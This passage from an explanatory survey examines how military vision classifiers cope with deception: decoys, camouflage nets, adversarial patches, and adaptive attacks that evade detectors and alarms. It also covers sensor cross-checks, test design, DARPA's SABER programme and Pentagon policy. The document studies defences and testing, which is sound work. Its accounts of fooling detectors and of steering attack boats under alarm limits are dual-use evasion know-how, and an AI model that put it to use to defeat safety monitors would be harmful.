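*Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (2024) describes a repair that Gendler and colleagues proposed in 2022. They calculate the misfit from noisy copies of the image, as in Gaussian smoothing. On the scale they use, an attack can then raise the misfit by at most the radius of the change to the image divided by the standard deviation of the noise. They raise the cutoff by the same amount, so a true label that would have been within the old cutoff is still within the new one after any permitted attack.

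Suppose the allowance raises the cutoff from 0.70 to 0.85. The set now includes every label that scores at least 0.15. An unaltered image with 0.72 for tank, 0.20 for truck and 0.08 for bus used to get {tank} and now gets {tank, truck}. In the earlier example, the analyst could check 160 cases a day. If larger sets doubled the usual referrals from 100 to 200, the defence would overload the analyst even without an attack.

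More noise would reduce the allowance, because its formula divides by the noise's standard deviation, but would also make the pictures harder to recognise. *Robust Conformal Consensus* (2026) still describes this method's sets as often too large, because the allowance grows in proportion to the permitted change.

According to *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024), the original method worked in experiments, but Yan and colleagues found its formal guarantee invalid. Their corrected version raises the cutoff further and often produces trivial sets, which contain every label on the list and so always include the right answer but give an operator no information. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* replaces the noisy copies with verifiers, programs that work out how far a network's outputs can move under a limited change.

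Later research has focused on making the prediction sets smaller and reducing the computation. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) replaces the separate worst-case calculations with one. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* needs only one noisy copy of each image, which would be much more practical on a drone than 100,000.

A related method, conformal risk control, limits other kinds of error besides leaving out the true label. An army could use it to set a detection threshold that keeps the average share of missed vehicles below, say, 10 percent, a limit that a calibration figure can't provide. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) explains that this is hard to make robust because engineers would need to know the worst possible loss under attack for every image they use to set the threshold, and finding that is itself a certification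 problem.

### Nets, dummies and large patches

Most of these guarantees apply only to changes within a radius, and the radii are small compared with the changes a crew can make to a vehicle. The largest radius Emde and colleagues tested, on ImageNet photographs, was 3.0, which allows 12 pixels to change by half the brightness range. A radius of 1.0 doesn't allow even one pixel to go from black to white, which takes a radius of 1.73.

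Suppose a vehicle fills 60 by 30 pixels and a camouflage net changes each of its pixel values by 0.2. That change has a radius of 14.7, about five times the largest one tested. Extending the guarantee that far is not practical, because on CIFAR-10 the bound on ECE had already reached about 0.5 at a radius of 1.0. Gendler and colleagues' robust conformal sets would have the same problem, since a fivefold radius requires a fivefold allowance and the sets would soon contain every label.

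A decoy doesn't fit the framework, because its picture isn't an altered version of another picture. If a dummy looked so much like a tank that its picture lay within the radius around the tank's picture, the guarantee would help the enemy. The label can't change within the radius, so the dummy would be certain to get the label "tank".

Conformal sets can partly handle decoys if "decoy" is one of the labels and the classifier has trained on dummies. In the earlier example with 50 tanks and 35 dummies that looked identical, a calibrated classifier would score each picture 0.59 for tank and 0.41 for decoy. With a cutoff of 0.70, the set is {tank, decoy}, which contains the true label for every such picture, however many dummies the enemy adds later. But every such picture then goes to an analyst, who may also be unable to tell the tanks from the dummies.

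Patches have their own guarantees, which assume a limit on the patch's area but not on the strength of its colours. *CertVLA* (2026), which applies the idea to models that control robots, describes a set of masks chosen so that at least one will completely cover any patch up to a given size, wherever it is. The system applies each mask to a separate copy of the image and runs the model on every copy. If all the copies get the same label, the patch can't have produced that label, because the copy with the patch hidden gets it too. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reduces the computation by using one round of masking instead of two, and improved certified accuracy by up to 13.4 percent over the leading earlier method.

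This kind of guarantee fits the case of a printed sheet on a roof much better than any radius does, but it covers the label, not the confidence score. It also often fails to apply. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) reports that leading patch-detection methods of this type can't certify one in four ImageNet images.

Patch size also limits the guarantee. The roof sheets that Du and colleagues printed would cover roughly 12 percent of a car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide. If a classifier looks at a picture cropped to the vehicle, a guarantee for patches of up to 2 percent of the picture would not apply to sheets that large. Larger masks would handle them but hide more of the car. A net or a full repaint covers the whole vehicle, so any mask that removed it would remove the vehicle too.

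*Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026), which deals with attacks on computer networks, does not assume a limit on the size of the change. It calculates the misfit only from traffic features that the attack leaves unchanged, so the attack can't affect it. A vehicle has few such features. Its length seen from above would stay the same under paint and most nets, but many trucks have the same length, and a dummy can copy it.

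## Can a system notice that it is being deceived?

No guarantee covers a good decoy or a fully repainted truck, so an army also needs ways to notice deception as it happens. Researchers have tried flagging unfamiliar images, training on attacked images, searching for patches and checking the camera against another sensor. Only the training changes the classifier's confidence score directly. The other methods raise an alarm but leave a false "civilian truck, 0.95" on the screen, so they help only if the operator or the software acts on the alarm.

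### Images unlike the training data

Out-of-distribution detectors give each image a familiarity score and raise an alarm when the score is too low. *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual ways of computing it. The simplest uses the classifier's top softmax score. Another measures how far an image lies from the training images of each class. Just before it computes the logits, a network reduces the image to a list of numbers, called features. Suppose one feature averages 10 for tank images, with a standard deviation of 2. An image with a value of 11 is half a standard deviation from the tank average, and an image with a value of 20 is five standard deviations away. The method combines all the features into one distance for each class and uses the distance to the nearest class. Other detectors are separate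 networks that learn from examples to tell familiar images from unfamiliar ones.

A check of how far an image is from the training data might have warned the Air Force team whose recogniser failed on a new viewing angle. But a deceiver can target that check's score just like any other.

Researchers usually grade these detectors by AUROC, the probability that a random familiar image gets a higher familiarity score than a random unfamiliar one. A perfect detector scores 1, and one that guesses scores 0.5. Azizmalayeri and colleagues used CIFAR-10 photographs as the familiar images and eight other collections, including digits, birds and flowers, as the unfamiliar ones. Their attack could change each pixel value by up to 8/255 of the brightness range.

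| Detector | No attack | Unfamiliar images altered to look familiar | Familiar images altered to look strange | Both altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top softmax score | 0.975 | 0.172 | 0.448 | 0.002 |
| Distance from known classes | 0.995 | 0.495 | 0.136 | 0.000 |
| Trained on altered images (ATD) | 0.943 | 0.862 | 0.837 | 0.693 |

An AUROC of 0.000 means that nearly every digit and flower scored as more familiar than every CIFAR-10 photograph. ATD, the team's method, did much better, but its AUROC fell to 0.553 when CIFAR-100 was the familiar set and the team altered both the familiar and the unfamiliar images.

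Several earlier defences had looked stronger because their developers tested them with attacks on the classifier but not on the alarm. One of them, OSAD, had an AUROC of 0.813 against attacks meant to change the classifier's label and 0.544 against attacks on the familiarity score.

Newer detectors also suffer under attack. *TriScore* (2026), which combines three signals, never scored below 0.62, which is still weak, but every rival did worse on at least one network. Starting from large pre-trained vision models doesn't solve the problem either. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) describes one such detector whose AUROC fell from above 0.75 to between 0.21 and 0.34 under attack. A defence brought it back to between 0.59 and 0.76.

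A detector can also get worse at the one threshold an army uses while its AUROC stays steady, because AUROC averages over every possible threshold. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that a stronger attack lowered AUROC by only 6.72 percent but doubled the share of unfamiliar images accepted when the threshold was set to accept 95 percent of familiar ones.

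All these attacks changed pixels in image files. A good decoy can get past a detector of unfamiliar images without such changes, because it already looks familiar. The detector should do better against the striped Russian trucks, because their paint is unusual, but it would also flag a new model of civilian truck or the first snow of the year. If it examines only the boxes that the object detector reports, it can't flag a vehicle that the object detector missed.

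### Training on attacked images

In *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022) studied how adversarial training affects confidence scores. They compared 71 networks that other teams had adversarially trained, each with an ordinarily trained network of the same design, mostly on the small images of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

The adversarially trained networks gave lower confidence scores in general and were consistently less overconfident when wrong. The difference mattered most under a white-box attack similar to those used in training. Under that attack, the ordinary networks gave higher scores to their wrong outputs than to their right ones, so a strict threshold would have kept the errors. The adversarially trained networks gave their errors lower scores, so a threshold could filter out many of them.

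Grabinski and colleagues report an average ECE on unaltered CIFAR-10 images of 0.19 for the adversarially trained networks and 0.67 for the ordinary ones. The 0.67 is hard to accept because ordinary networks usually get more than 90 percent of these images right and the team describes them as highly confident, so their confidence scores can't differ from their accuracy by nearly that much. The number looks more like an average confidence score on wrong outputs, which the team also measured. Their plots of confidence scores on right and wrong outputs are better evidence that the adversarially trained networks are less overconfident.

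Much of the advantage disappeared under a different attack that alters random squares of the image without access to the model. Under it, the ordinary networks were at least as accurate as the adversarially trained ones, and their scores separated right outputs from wrong ones about as well. Grabinski and colleagues concluded that adversarial training had fitted the networks to the kinds of attack they had already seen. They also found that the adversarially trained networks were not always better calibrated on unaltered images. Consistent with this, Emde and colleagues' adversarially trained ImageNet model had a higher calibration error on such images than the ordinary one.

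Adversarial training reduces accuracy on ordinary images, and *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that it also scales poorly to larger models. Training a network to resist faint pixel changes does not teach it to recognize decoys such as inflatable tanks.

Lowering the scores of false labels helps against relabelling, but a defence against a patch that hides a car needs to keep the car's true score high. *ARMOR* (Wang, Lau and colleagues, 2026) worked on this problem using the side-street footage that Du and colleagues had used for their printed patterns, with 780 images for training and 63 for testing. Standard adversarial training was unstable with so few images and gave bad results in every setting.

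Instead, they first retrained a YOLOv3 detector on pictures of the street in the ordinary way. They then blacked out everything outside the labelled cars and pasted patches of random pixels onto the cars, so that the detector had to rely on the parts of each car still visible. After this stage the detector reported many false objects, apparently because it had learned to treat anything that wasn't black as a car. A last stage, which mixed whole pictures back in, removed most of these false detections.

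The table compares the result with that of a detector the team retrained on the same street, with simulated weather but without the masks or random patches. Average precision is on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Measure | No patch | Patch computed on the original detector | Patch computed against the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, ordinary retraining | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| Average score, ARMOR | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
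| Average precision, ordinary retraining | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Average precision, ARMOR | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

In the last column the two detectors have almost the same average precision but very different confidence scores. Average precision depends only on the order of the scores, so a detector does well if its cars score 0.14 and everything else scores less. At a threshold of 0.5, almost none of those cars would appear on the operator's screen, and a buyer who compared only average precision would miss this difference. Four other defences, including two that look for the patch, scored no better than 0.30 against patches computed with knowledge of the defence.

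ARMOR's 0.62 is also an average, with a standard deviation of 0.20. If the scores follow a bell curve, roughly a quarter of the cars scored below 0.5. Wang and colleagues then varied the attack in five ways, and the most effective version, which started from a random pattern, cut the average to 0.48.

They also printed a patch and fixed it to a car's roof. The original detector gave the car an average score of 0.01, the ordinarily retrained detector 0.38 and ARMOR 0.75. The pattern had been computed on the original detector, so the test doesn't show how ARMOR would handle a printed pattern designed to defeat it. In a test with palm-sized model cars blurred by motion, ARMOR scored the cars at 0.65 without the patch and 0.59 with it, while the ordinarily retrained detector scored them at 0.95 and 0.23.

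ARMOR does not address decoys and could make some of them more effective. A detector that has learned to ignore the background may be more likely to report an inflatable bridge as a real one, even where there is no road.

### Looking for the patch

A printed patch that misleads a detector often looks garish, so a second detector might find the patch itself. Van Etten (2022) tested this in *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery*. He pasted ten published patches, including some by Adhikari and colleagues, into satellite images and trained a detector to find them. On 1,029 separate test images, the detector had an F1 score of 0.999, where 1 means that it found every patch and reported no false ones.

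Van Etten suggested in a blog post on the test, *The Promises and Perils of Adversarial Camouflage*, that if patches are so easy to find, it hardly matters whether they confuse an aircraft detector. But the test images contained the same ten patches as the training images, so the result shows that a detector can learn patterns it has been given. This is useful against an enemy who keeps using the same patches.

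In a harder test, he computed 24 new patches to hide buses, cars, trucks and vans in drone images, and trained a patch detector on ten of them. The patch detector's F1 averaged 0.75 on those ten and 0.64 on the other 14. It was only 0.13 and 0.12 on two black-and-white patches, which he thought differed too much from the training set. One of these two was the most effective of the 24 at hiding vehicles, cutting the vehicle detector's F1 from 0.55 to 0.25.

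For most of the patches, though, a deceiver faces a trade-off, because larger and more opaque patches hid vehicles better but were easier to find. On average, the patch detector found patches more reliably than the vehicle detector had found uncovered vehicles. Detecting a patch is also unusually informative, because few ordinary trucks carry one. An enemy could respond by laying printed sheets in empty fields, each of which would take up some of an analyst's time.

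Some defences also blank out the patch and run the object detector on the cleaned picture, which can bring a hidden object's score back above the threshold. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared nine practical defences of various kinds on pictures of people, using 94 patches and 11 detectors. Without a defence, average precision was 30.7 on a scale from 0 to 100. The best defence, NutNet, raised it to 76.5 overall, but to only 55.8 against its worst combination of patch and detector. Another, PAD, nearly matched NutNet's overall score but took about 30 seconds per image, far too long for a drone that is choosing a target.

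NAPGuard located patches more accurately than the other defences, but it did not protect the detector best. An F1 score for finding patches, like Van Etten's, is therefore an uncertain guide to how many hidden objects a system would recover. Zheng and colleagues also found that natural-looking patches were harder to defend against, because they resemble ordinary image content. The vehicles that Fang and colleagues repainted to imitate their surroundings would pose the same problem.

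### Deceivers who know the defence

An adaptive deceiver takes the alarm into account when computing the pattern. At each step, the program looks for a change that lowers both the classifier's score for the true label and the alarm's score, so the finished pattern misleads the classifier without setting off the alarm.

Adaptive attacks have often succeeded. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* recounts that Carlini and Wagner evaded ten proposed detection methods, and that Athalye and colleagues got past seven of nine defences from a single 2018 conference. Tramèr and colleagues later broke all thirteen defences they examined, which dated from 2018 to 2020. Zheng and colleagues report that adaptive attacks can also get past many patch defences, although those with complex or random components resisted relatively well.

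*Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) cites a 2022 paper by Tramèr for the point that, against a fully informed attacker, detecting altered images can be as hard as classifying them correctly. If so, a detector that seems to solve the problem while robust classifiers still perform poorly has probably not been tested against a strong enough attack.

One attempted defense adds a second network, a verifier, which starts as a copy of the classifier. The verifier then trains on images that fooled the classifier and were also hard for the verifier. When the classifier labels an image "truck", the system rejects the image if the verifier gives "truck" too low a probability. The rejection threshold was set so that the system rejected about 5 percent of unaltered images.

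The team then attacked both networks together. When the attack limited the change to each pixel, as in training, 51 to 58 percent of the altered images that fooled the classifier also got past the verifier. When it limited the total size of the change instead, 96 and 95 percent got past on two image collections and 38 percent on a third. The verifier still did substantially better than simpler alarms attacked in the same way. An alarm that misses half of the successful attacks is useful, but an operator can't treat the lack of a warning as evidence that an image is genuine.

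*A Few Large Shifts* (2025) reports a more encouraging result. It counts a success whenever the system labels an attacked image correctly or raises an alarm. The detector alone succeeded on 21 to 23 percent of images, at a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, and the detector paired with a second component called ATC succeeded on about 93 percent. Other teams have broken many earlier defences that did well in their developers' tests, so an army would want independent teams to attack this one before relying on it.

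Most of these attackers had full access to the defence and could alter any pixel. A crew with paint and nets has neither advantage, and it may not know how the enemy's system detects deception. It could learn more from a crashed enemy drone whose software was intact.

### Comparing the camera with another sensor

An attack on the camera doesn't change what a radar measures. *When appearance and motion disagree*, by Jon Reifschneider of Duke University, applies this to defending ports and anchored ships against uncrewed boats. Houthi forces in the Red Sea have used converted fishing boats as uncrewed attack boats, some carrying dummies that could make them look crewed.

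Besides running white-box and black-box tests, Reifschneider tested hull patches computed on a detector of the same family as the target but a different size. These hid 18 to 29 percent of the boats from the target. Across 420 attempts, no patch made a detector label a hostile boat as fishing or recreational. The true rate would probably be below 1 percent if the attempts were independent, but they reused a few dozen pictures.

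A boat hidden from the camera still leaves a radar track with no matching camera detection, but a boat that looks harmless to the camera has a match and raises no alarm. Reifschneider therefore assumed that a physical disguise had succeeded and tested whether the boat's movement would give it away. He didn't disguise a boat or measure how often a camera would mislabel one.

He had no recordings of real attacks either. In place of radar data, he used a week of transponder tracks from ordinary vessels off the United States. He kept each recorded approach up to a chosen distance from a berth or anchorage and replaced the rest with a simulated attack.

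Two checks then compared the movement with the camera's label. For a boat labelled recreational, the speed check raised an alarm above 21.9 knots. The closing-speed check, which counted only speed toward the protected site, raised one above 10.9 knots. This limit can be lower because pleasure boats often go fast but seldom head straight for a berth at that speed. The table covers boats with a recreational label that began their attack within four nautical miles.

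| Attack path | Speed check | Closing-speed check |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, 10 knots | 11% | 27% |
| Direct, 15 knots | 12% | 94% |
| Direct, 20 knots | 12% | 95% |
| Direct, 30 knots | 96% | 99% |
| 60 degrees off the direct line, 20 knots | 11% | 27% |
| 70 degrees off the direct line, 30 knots | 99% | 27% |

Most of the alarms at 11 and 12 percent were false, and the boat's recorded, harmless movement would have set them off anyway. The same is true of the 27 percent at 10 knots.

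The last two rows come from an attacker who knows the checks. Closing speed is the boat's speed multiplied by the cosine of the angle between its course and the direct line to the target. At 20 knots and 60 degrees, that gives 10 knots, just under the limit. To keep the same closing speed at 30 knots, a boat has to steer about 70 degrees off the line, but it then fails the speed check.

A boat that stays below both limits needs at least 31 minutes to arrive from six nautical miles, compared with about 17 for a direct run at 20 knots. The longer approach gives patrols and lookouts more chances to notice it. An attacker can also approach at an angle and turn toward the target at the last mile. The checks flagged 92 percent of boats that did this, but the median warning was only half a minute.

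The camera's label added little to the result. When Reifschneider gave every type of vessel the same closing-speed limit, detection at 20 knots fell only from 95 to 90 percent. Most of the protection came from the radar and from knowing which site to protect, and neither depends on a camera that the enemy may have deceived. An earlier check for self-driving cars, PercepGuard, measured movement with the camera, so an attack on the camera could corrupt both the label and the movement it was compared with.

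Together, the two checks raised false alarms on 4.9 percent of ordinary approaches and on 12.3 percent of those by recreational craft. The second rate matters more because a fast hostile boat would most plausibly pose as a recreational one. If 1,000 pleasure boats and one attacker approach a port, the system would raise about 123 false alarms and at most one correct alarm.

The study was entirely digital. It used transponder tracks, which lack the gaps and false echoes of radar, and Reifschneider assumed that the system always matched each track to the right boat on camera. The simulated attackers also changed speed instantly and never weaved. He presents the results as a guide to what deserves a field trial, not as an estimate of performance in a real port.

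Checking movement would probably help less on land. A military truck painted white uses the same roads as civilian trucks and drives at about the same speed, so its movement fits the false label.

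## What must a test measure to say something about deception?

Many of these alarms worked well until someone tried to evade them, and an ordinary classifier test includes nobody trying to do that. Testers collect pictures of tanks, trucks and empty fields, run the classifier and compare its outputs with the correct labels. Few or none of the pictures show dummies. Nobody searches for the classifier's weak points or changes tactics after seeing the results. More pictures of the same kind would make the ECE estimate more precise, but they would not measure how the classifier handles deception.

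The result of a deception test depends on who the deceiver is. A crew with a tin of paint and a laboratory with a copy of the network will get different results against the same classifier. Testers therefore need to settle the deceiver's aim, knowledge, materials, budget and freedom to adapt before they see any results. Otherwise they may choose, even unintentionally, conditions that favour the figure they hope for. In 2022, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at the research organisation RAND ran into a version of this problem. They reproduced many published attacks but failed with others, which made them suspect that some published results were "likely cherry-picked examples" (*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*).

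### Settling who the deceiver is

A test needs separate counts for hiding an object and for changing its label. In *When appearance and motion disagree*, Reifschneider counted a boat as hidden only if every prediction that overlapped it fell below the detection threshold. He counted it as relabelled only if the detector recognised it as hostile without the patch and reported a harmless type with it. He also reported the share of boats hidden after excluding those that simulated viewing conditions, such as motion blur or a low camera angle, had hidden without a patch, because including them would have overstated the patch's effect.

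Reifschneider's patches never got a boat labelled as something else, but he also cites Shapira and colleagues, who made a detector report a car as a bus in more than 90 percent of both digital and physical trials. The boat results therefore don't show whether a tank can pass for a truck, and testers have to try the pairs of labels that matter to them.

It is harder to decide how much the deceiver in a test should know about the classifier, because testers don't know what a real enemy knows. Zhang and colleagues tested five levels of knowledge on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, using a classifier that was right on 73 percent of the unaltered pictures. When the attacker did not have the classifier itself, the team trained a substitute, used it to compute changes to every pixel, and tested the altered pictures on the original.

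| What the attacker had | Accuracy on altered pictures |
|---|---|
| The classifier itself | 8% |
| Its training pictures and its design | 10% |
| Its design only | 15% |
| Its training pictures only | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |

Secrecy preserved only ten percentage points of accuracy. When the team blurred the substitute model's training images to imitate an enemy with different cameras, accuracy rose from 18 to 20 percent. The team still advises the Pentagon to protect its training data and model weights, though it acknowledges in a note that revealing such details gave the attacker only a minor advantage in this experiment.

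The team suggests that the substitute may have been so good because the classifier was small and the pictures in the collection are alike. Access mattered more in the boat study, where the patch was much less effective against a detector of a different design. An army can't tell from either study how much secrecy would protect its own system, and would have to measure that at several levels of access.

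A test must also account for the enemy's materials and budget. Zhang and colleagues imagined an American force searching for one valuable enemy vehicle with cameras, imaging radar and intercepted communications. They assumed that the enemy could change only physical things and the signals it sent out. An enemy who had broken into the network that carries the images could alter them directly, but could also do much more destructive things there.

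For the radar, the team simulated corner reflectors about 30 centimetres wide. Placing one on each vehicle cut the detector's mean average precision from 57 to 32, on a scale from 0 to 100. Reflectors scattered at random around the scene had no effect. After the team retrained the detector on pictures with reflectors, its precision on vehicles with reflectors returned to 56. They concluded that the tactic was poor, partly because the bright reflections would attract attention. But they tested the retrained detector on the same kind of deception they had used to train it, and they did not try larger reflectors, which they expected could hide a vehicle completely.

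Testers should also include the crudest methods. In a test on voice recordings, a program that recognises speakers was right 82 percent of the time. Its accuracy fell to 70 percent under a computed attack, 56 percent with added static, and 32 percent at a lower sampling rate. The comparison is a little unfair because the team had designed the computed attack to mislead a transcription program. Still, a test with computed patterns alone would have missed the two methods that lowered accuracy the most.

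Testers must also decide which part of the system they are testing. Zhang and colleagues expected a combination of sensors to defeat most attempts at hiding, but warned that a badly designed combination can fail too. Their example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle in Arizona in 2018. In the last 5.6 seconds before the crash, the software changed its classification of her at least six times. Each time it discarded the record of her movement, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. By their count, two of the three kinds of sensor failed to identify her, so a majority vote would have failed as well. A patch that makes a vehicle's label keep changing could cause the same failure in a military system that discards movement records in this way, even if each camera's score looked acceptable.

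Finally, testers need to decide whether the deceiver may adapt. Zhang and colleagues left adaptive deceivers for later research. A test with one attempt measures how the system handles a surprise, while a test with several rounds is closer to a war that lasts for months. Reifschneider's attackers could change course to get under his alarm limits, but he set those limits using only ordinary traffic. If testers adjust a threshold after seeing the deceptions, they should then test it on new ones.

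### What has changed since 2022

RAND's main conclusion was that attacks meant to hide objects pose less risk to the Pentagon than academic research implies. The team thought such attacks were too hard to carry out and expected cheaper methods to work better. It based this partly on its desert test, in which patterns disturbed the detectors only when the drone flew below roughly 30 metres. To work against a surveillance aircraft some 250 kilometres away, a pattern would have to be at least the size of a football field. The team therefore considered patterns feasible only for targets that rarely move, and ruled out putting them on sheets on a vehicle's roof or in its camouflage paint.

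This depends on the distance. An attack drone that flies to its target gets close enough to see a small pattern clearly, though by then it may already have selected the target. Fang and colleagues' computed camouflage has since misled detectors it was not designed for, and Russian crews do repaint their trucks. Nobody has yet published a test of a computed design on a full-size moving vehicle. RAND's practical doubts are therefore still partly justified, but its reason for ruling out camouflage paint looks much weaker.

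Another of its arguments was weak from the start. The argument is that if a pattern hides a vehicle in 99 percent of frames, a detector running at 30 frames a second should still find it about once every 3.3 seconds. The team states that this assumes independent errors. But misses caused by a pattern on a roof would probably cluster, as they do under a net, and leave much longer gaps between detections.

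The conclusion also doesn't cover decoys. The team studied only hiding because of limited time and resources and the sponsor's preference. Anyone who cites RAND as evidence that deception is a minor problem for military AI is therefore extending the conclusion to decoys such as inflatable tanks.

### Four figures instead of one

Once testers have settled the deceiver, four figures say more about the system than its ECE.

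The spread of scores on wrong outputs shows whether a threshold could catch them. An average can hide this, since errors that average 0.8 may all score close to 0.8, or half may score 0.6 and half almost 1. Accuracy among high-scoring outputs shows how often the system is right when it acts without human review, and testers need to measure it separately for each kind of deception. They also need to count missed objects separately, because those have no score. The rate of forced abstention is the share of cases that the system passes to an analyst under deception, which testers can compare with the share on benign data.

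Suppose two systems have the same ECE on benign data, and each refers 10 percent of benign cases to an analyst. Both report nothing below a score of 0.5, refer cases that score between 0.5 and 0.8, and act on anything higher. The deception test has 400 scenes: 100 tanks in the open, 100 dummies, 100 tanks under nets and 100 military trucks repainted to look civilian. The numbers in the table are invented.

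| Invented test result | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| ECE on benign data | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Middle half of the scores on wrong outputs | 0.86 to 0.95 | 0.61 to 0.81 |
| Accuracy at 0.8 or above, open tanks and dummies | 0.53 (90 of 170) | 0.80 (80 of 100) |
| Accuracy at 0.8 or above, repainted trucks | 0.25 (20 of 80) | 0.75 (45 of 60) |
| Accuracy at 0.8 or above, tanks under nets | 1.00 (10 of 10) | 1.00 (15 of 15) |
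| Tanks under nets that the system missed | 70 of 100 | 25 of 100 |
| Scenes referred to an analyst | 60 of 400 | 185 of 400 |

System A usually gives its mistakes high confidence scores, and it acts on 80 of the 100 dummies, while System B acts on 20. The row for tanks under nets shows why misses need a separate count. Everything either system reports there with a high score is a tank, so both have perfect accuracy, but System A fails to report 70 of the tanks.

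System B isn't better for every army. It refers 46 percent of the scenes, too many for the analyst in the earlier example, who could check 160 cases a day. An army with many analysts might choose System B. An army whose drones must act alone can't refer cases, so it would have to decide whether attacking dummies is worse than ignoring tanks. Unlike the ECE, the four figures show that this choice exists, though they don't settle it.

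The accuracy for dummies also depends on the mix of objects in the test. With 300 dummies to 100 tanks, it would fall to 0.27 for System A and 0.57 for System B. Testers should also report what share of real tanks and what share of dummies pass the threshold. For System A, 90 percent of the tanks and 80 percent of the dummies pass. For System B, the shares are 80 and 20 percent. A commander can then work out the accuracy for any number of dummies the enemy might have.

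A small test can make a classifier look more accurate than it is. If System A's true accuracy on high-scoring netted tanks were only 0.75, it would still get ten out of ten about one time in 18. The problem is worse when several pictures show the same object. Reifschneider built several simulated attacks from each recorded voyage, so he based his margins of error on the number of voyages rather than the number of attacks, which made them wider. A hundred photographs of one inflatable tank likewise provide a lot of evidence about that tank but little about inflatable tanks in general.

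### What DARPA measures

In March 2025, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, invited bids for a programme that attacks military AI in realistic exercises. In its call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), DARPA calls it an open question whether attacks that work in laboratories would do as much damage in practice. According to DARPA, the programme's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, thinks there is no well-developed way to test for such weaknesses in AI-enabled battlefield systems already in use.

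DARPA's SABER program defines many of the conditions that a deception test must define. DARPA planned two nine-month exercises. In one, attackers try to slow down a self-driving ground vehicle, and in the other they try to make drones fail at missions such as reconnaissance or strikes. They may use printed patterns, electronic interference or computer intrusion, but they get no passwords or model weights in advance. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), DARPA's answers to bidders, adds that the agency will vary the attackers' access from white-box to what it calls hidden-box, and will experiment with how easy the attacks are to notice. The attackers have to consider several sensors at once, and they learn from each round.

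To measure success, DARPA uses one formula:

ARTE = 1 ÷ (θ_P *P* + θ_T *T* + θ_C *C*).

ARTE stands for AI Red Team Effectiveness. *P* is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without one, so a drone that normally completes 80 percent of its missions but 40 percent under attack has a *P* of 0.5. *T* and *C* are the time and cost of the attack, scaled from 0 to 1, and each θ is a weight that DARPA sets for the exercise. The attackers should raise ARTE by 40 percent between the first month and the ninth.

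The formula accounts for the deceiver's budget, which few of the academic studies do, but it measures the attackers more than the system. If the three weights are equal and *P*, *T* and *C* are all 0.6, ARTE is 1.67. If the attackers then cut time and cost to 0.34 each, ARTE rises by 40 percent to 2.33, although the drone performs no worse.

The formula has no term for confidence either. A drone would fail its mission and lower *P* in the same way whether it attacked a dummy with a confidence score of 0.97, never saw the tank, or saw the tank but declined to act. DARPA could record the scores and report them separately at little extra cost. But it requires a secret clearance for the exercises and reviews all publications in advance, so the public may never learn how confident the systems were. DARPA also excludes work on making the systems more robust, although the attackers will tell the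 systems' owners what they found.

### What the Pentagon's rules ask for

The Pentagon's policy on testing and deploying autonomous weapons is the January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) quotes a letter from Senator Ruben Gallego to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, in which he wrote that the directive ensures such weapons are "suitably robust to adversarial manipulation". Depending on how strictly an official reads "suitably", both systems in the table could meet this standard, or neither might.

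That wording may no longer be in force. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it annually after that. The deadline fell in early September (NOTUS, *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the order's goals include AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", which again does not specify what a system must withstand. In his letter, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if the revision shortened testing.

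The House Armed Services Committee approved a bill that would require the Pentagon to update the directive, and a Senate panel approved a more detailed bill, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Neither had passed the full Congress at that point.

A shorter test period would probably hurt deception tests more than ordinary ones. Testers can run a classifier on stored benign images overnight, but a deceiver needs time to build dummies, see how well they work and try again. A programme short of time could still measure the ECE but drop the later rounds of deception, and its test report would look much the same.

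### How long a result lasts

Even a thorough test covers only the deceptions that the testers tried. If the worst of them cuts accuracy to 0.53, the enemy can do at least that much damage with the same means, but the test sets no upper limit on the damage a new method could do. DARPA's target for SABER assumes that attackers will improve considerably within nine months. The swirls that appeared on a Russian truck after the stripes show how easily a crew can change a design in the field.

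Defenders also update their classifiers. Zhang and colleagues estimated that it takes days to weeks to develop a countermeasure to a known attack, hours to install new software and weeks to train people. Every update produces a classifier that nobody has tested against the older deceptions, so testers would have to keep those deceptions and run them again. A yearly review, like the one now planned for the directive, is far too slow to keep up with these changes. Test results also need a date, a software version and a list of the deceptions used.

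Before any of this can start, someone has to notice the deception. Zhang and colleagues gave no fixed time for that step, since it depends on luck and on how often people check the system's work. Decoys are easier to notice, because analysts may recognise one after a strike, and testers can then add that type of decoy to the next round. A missed tank usually leaves no record. A test collection built from experience in the field will therefore gain decoys faster than examples of successful camouflage, and accuracy on it may improve while the number of missed tanks grows.
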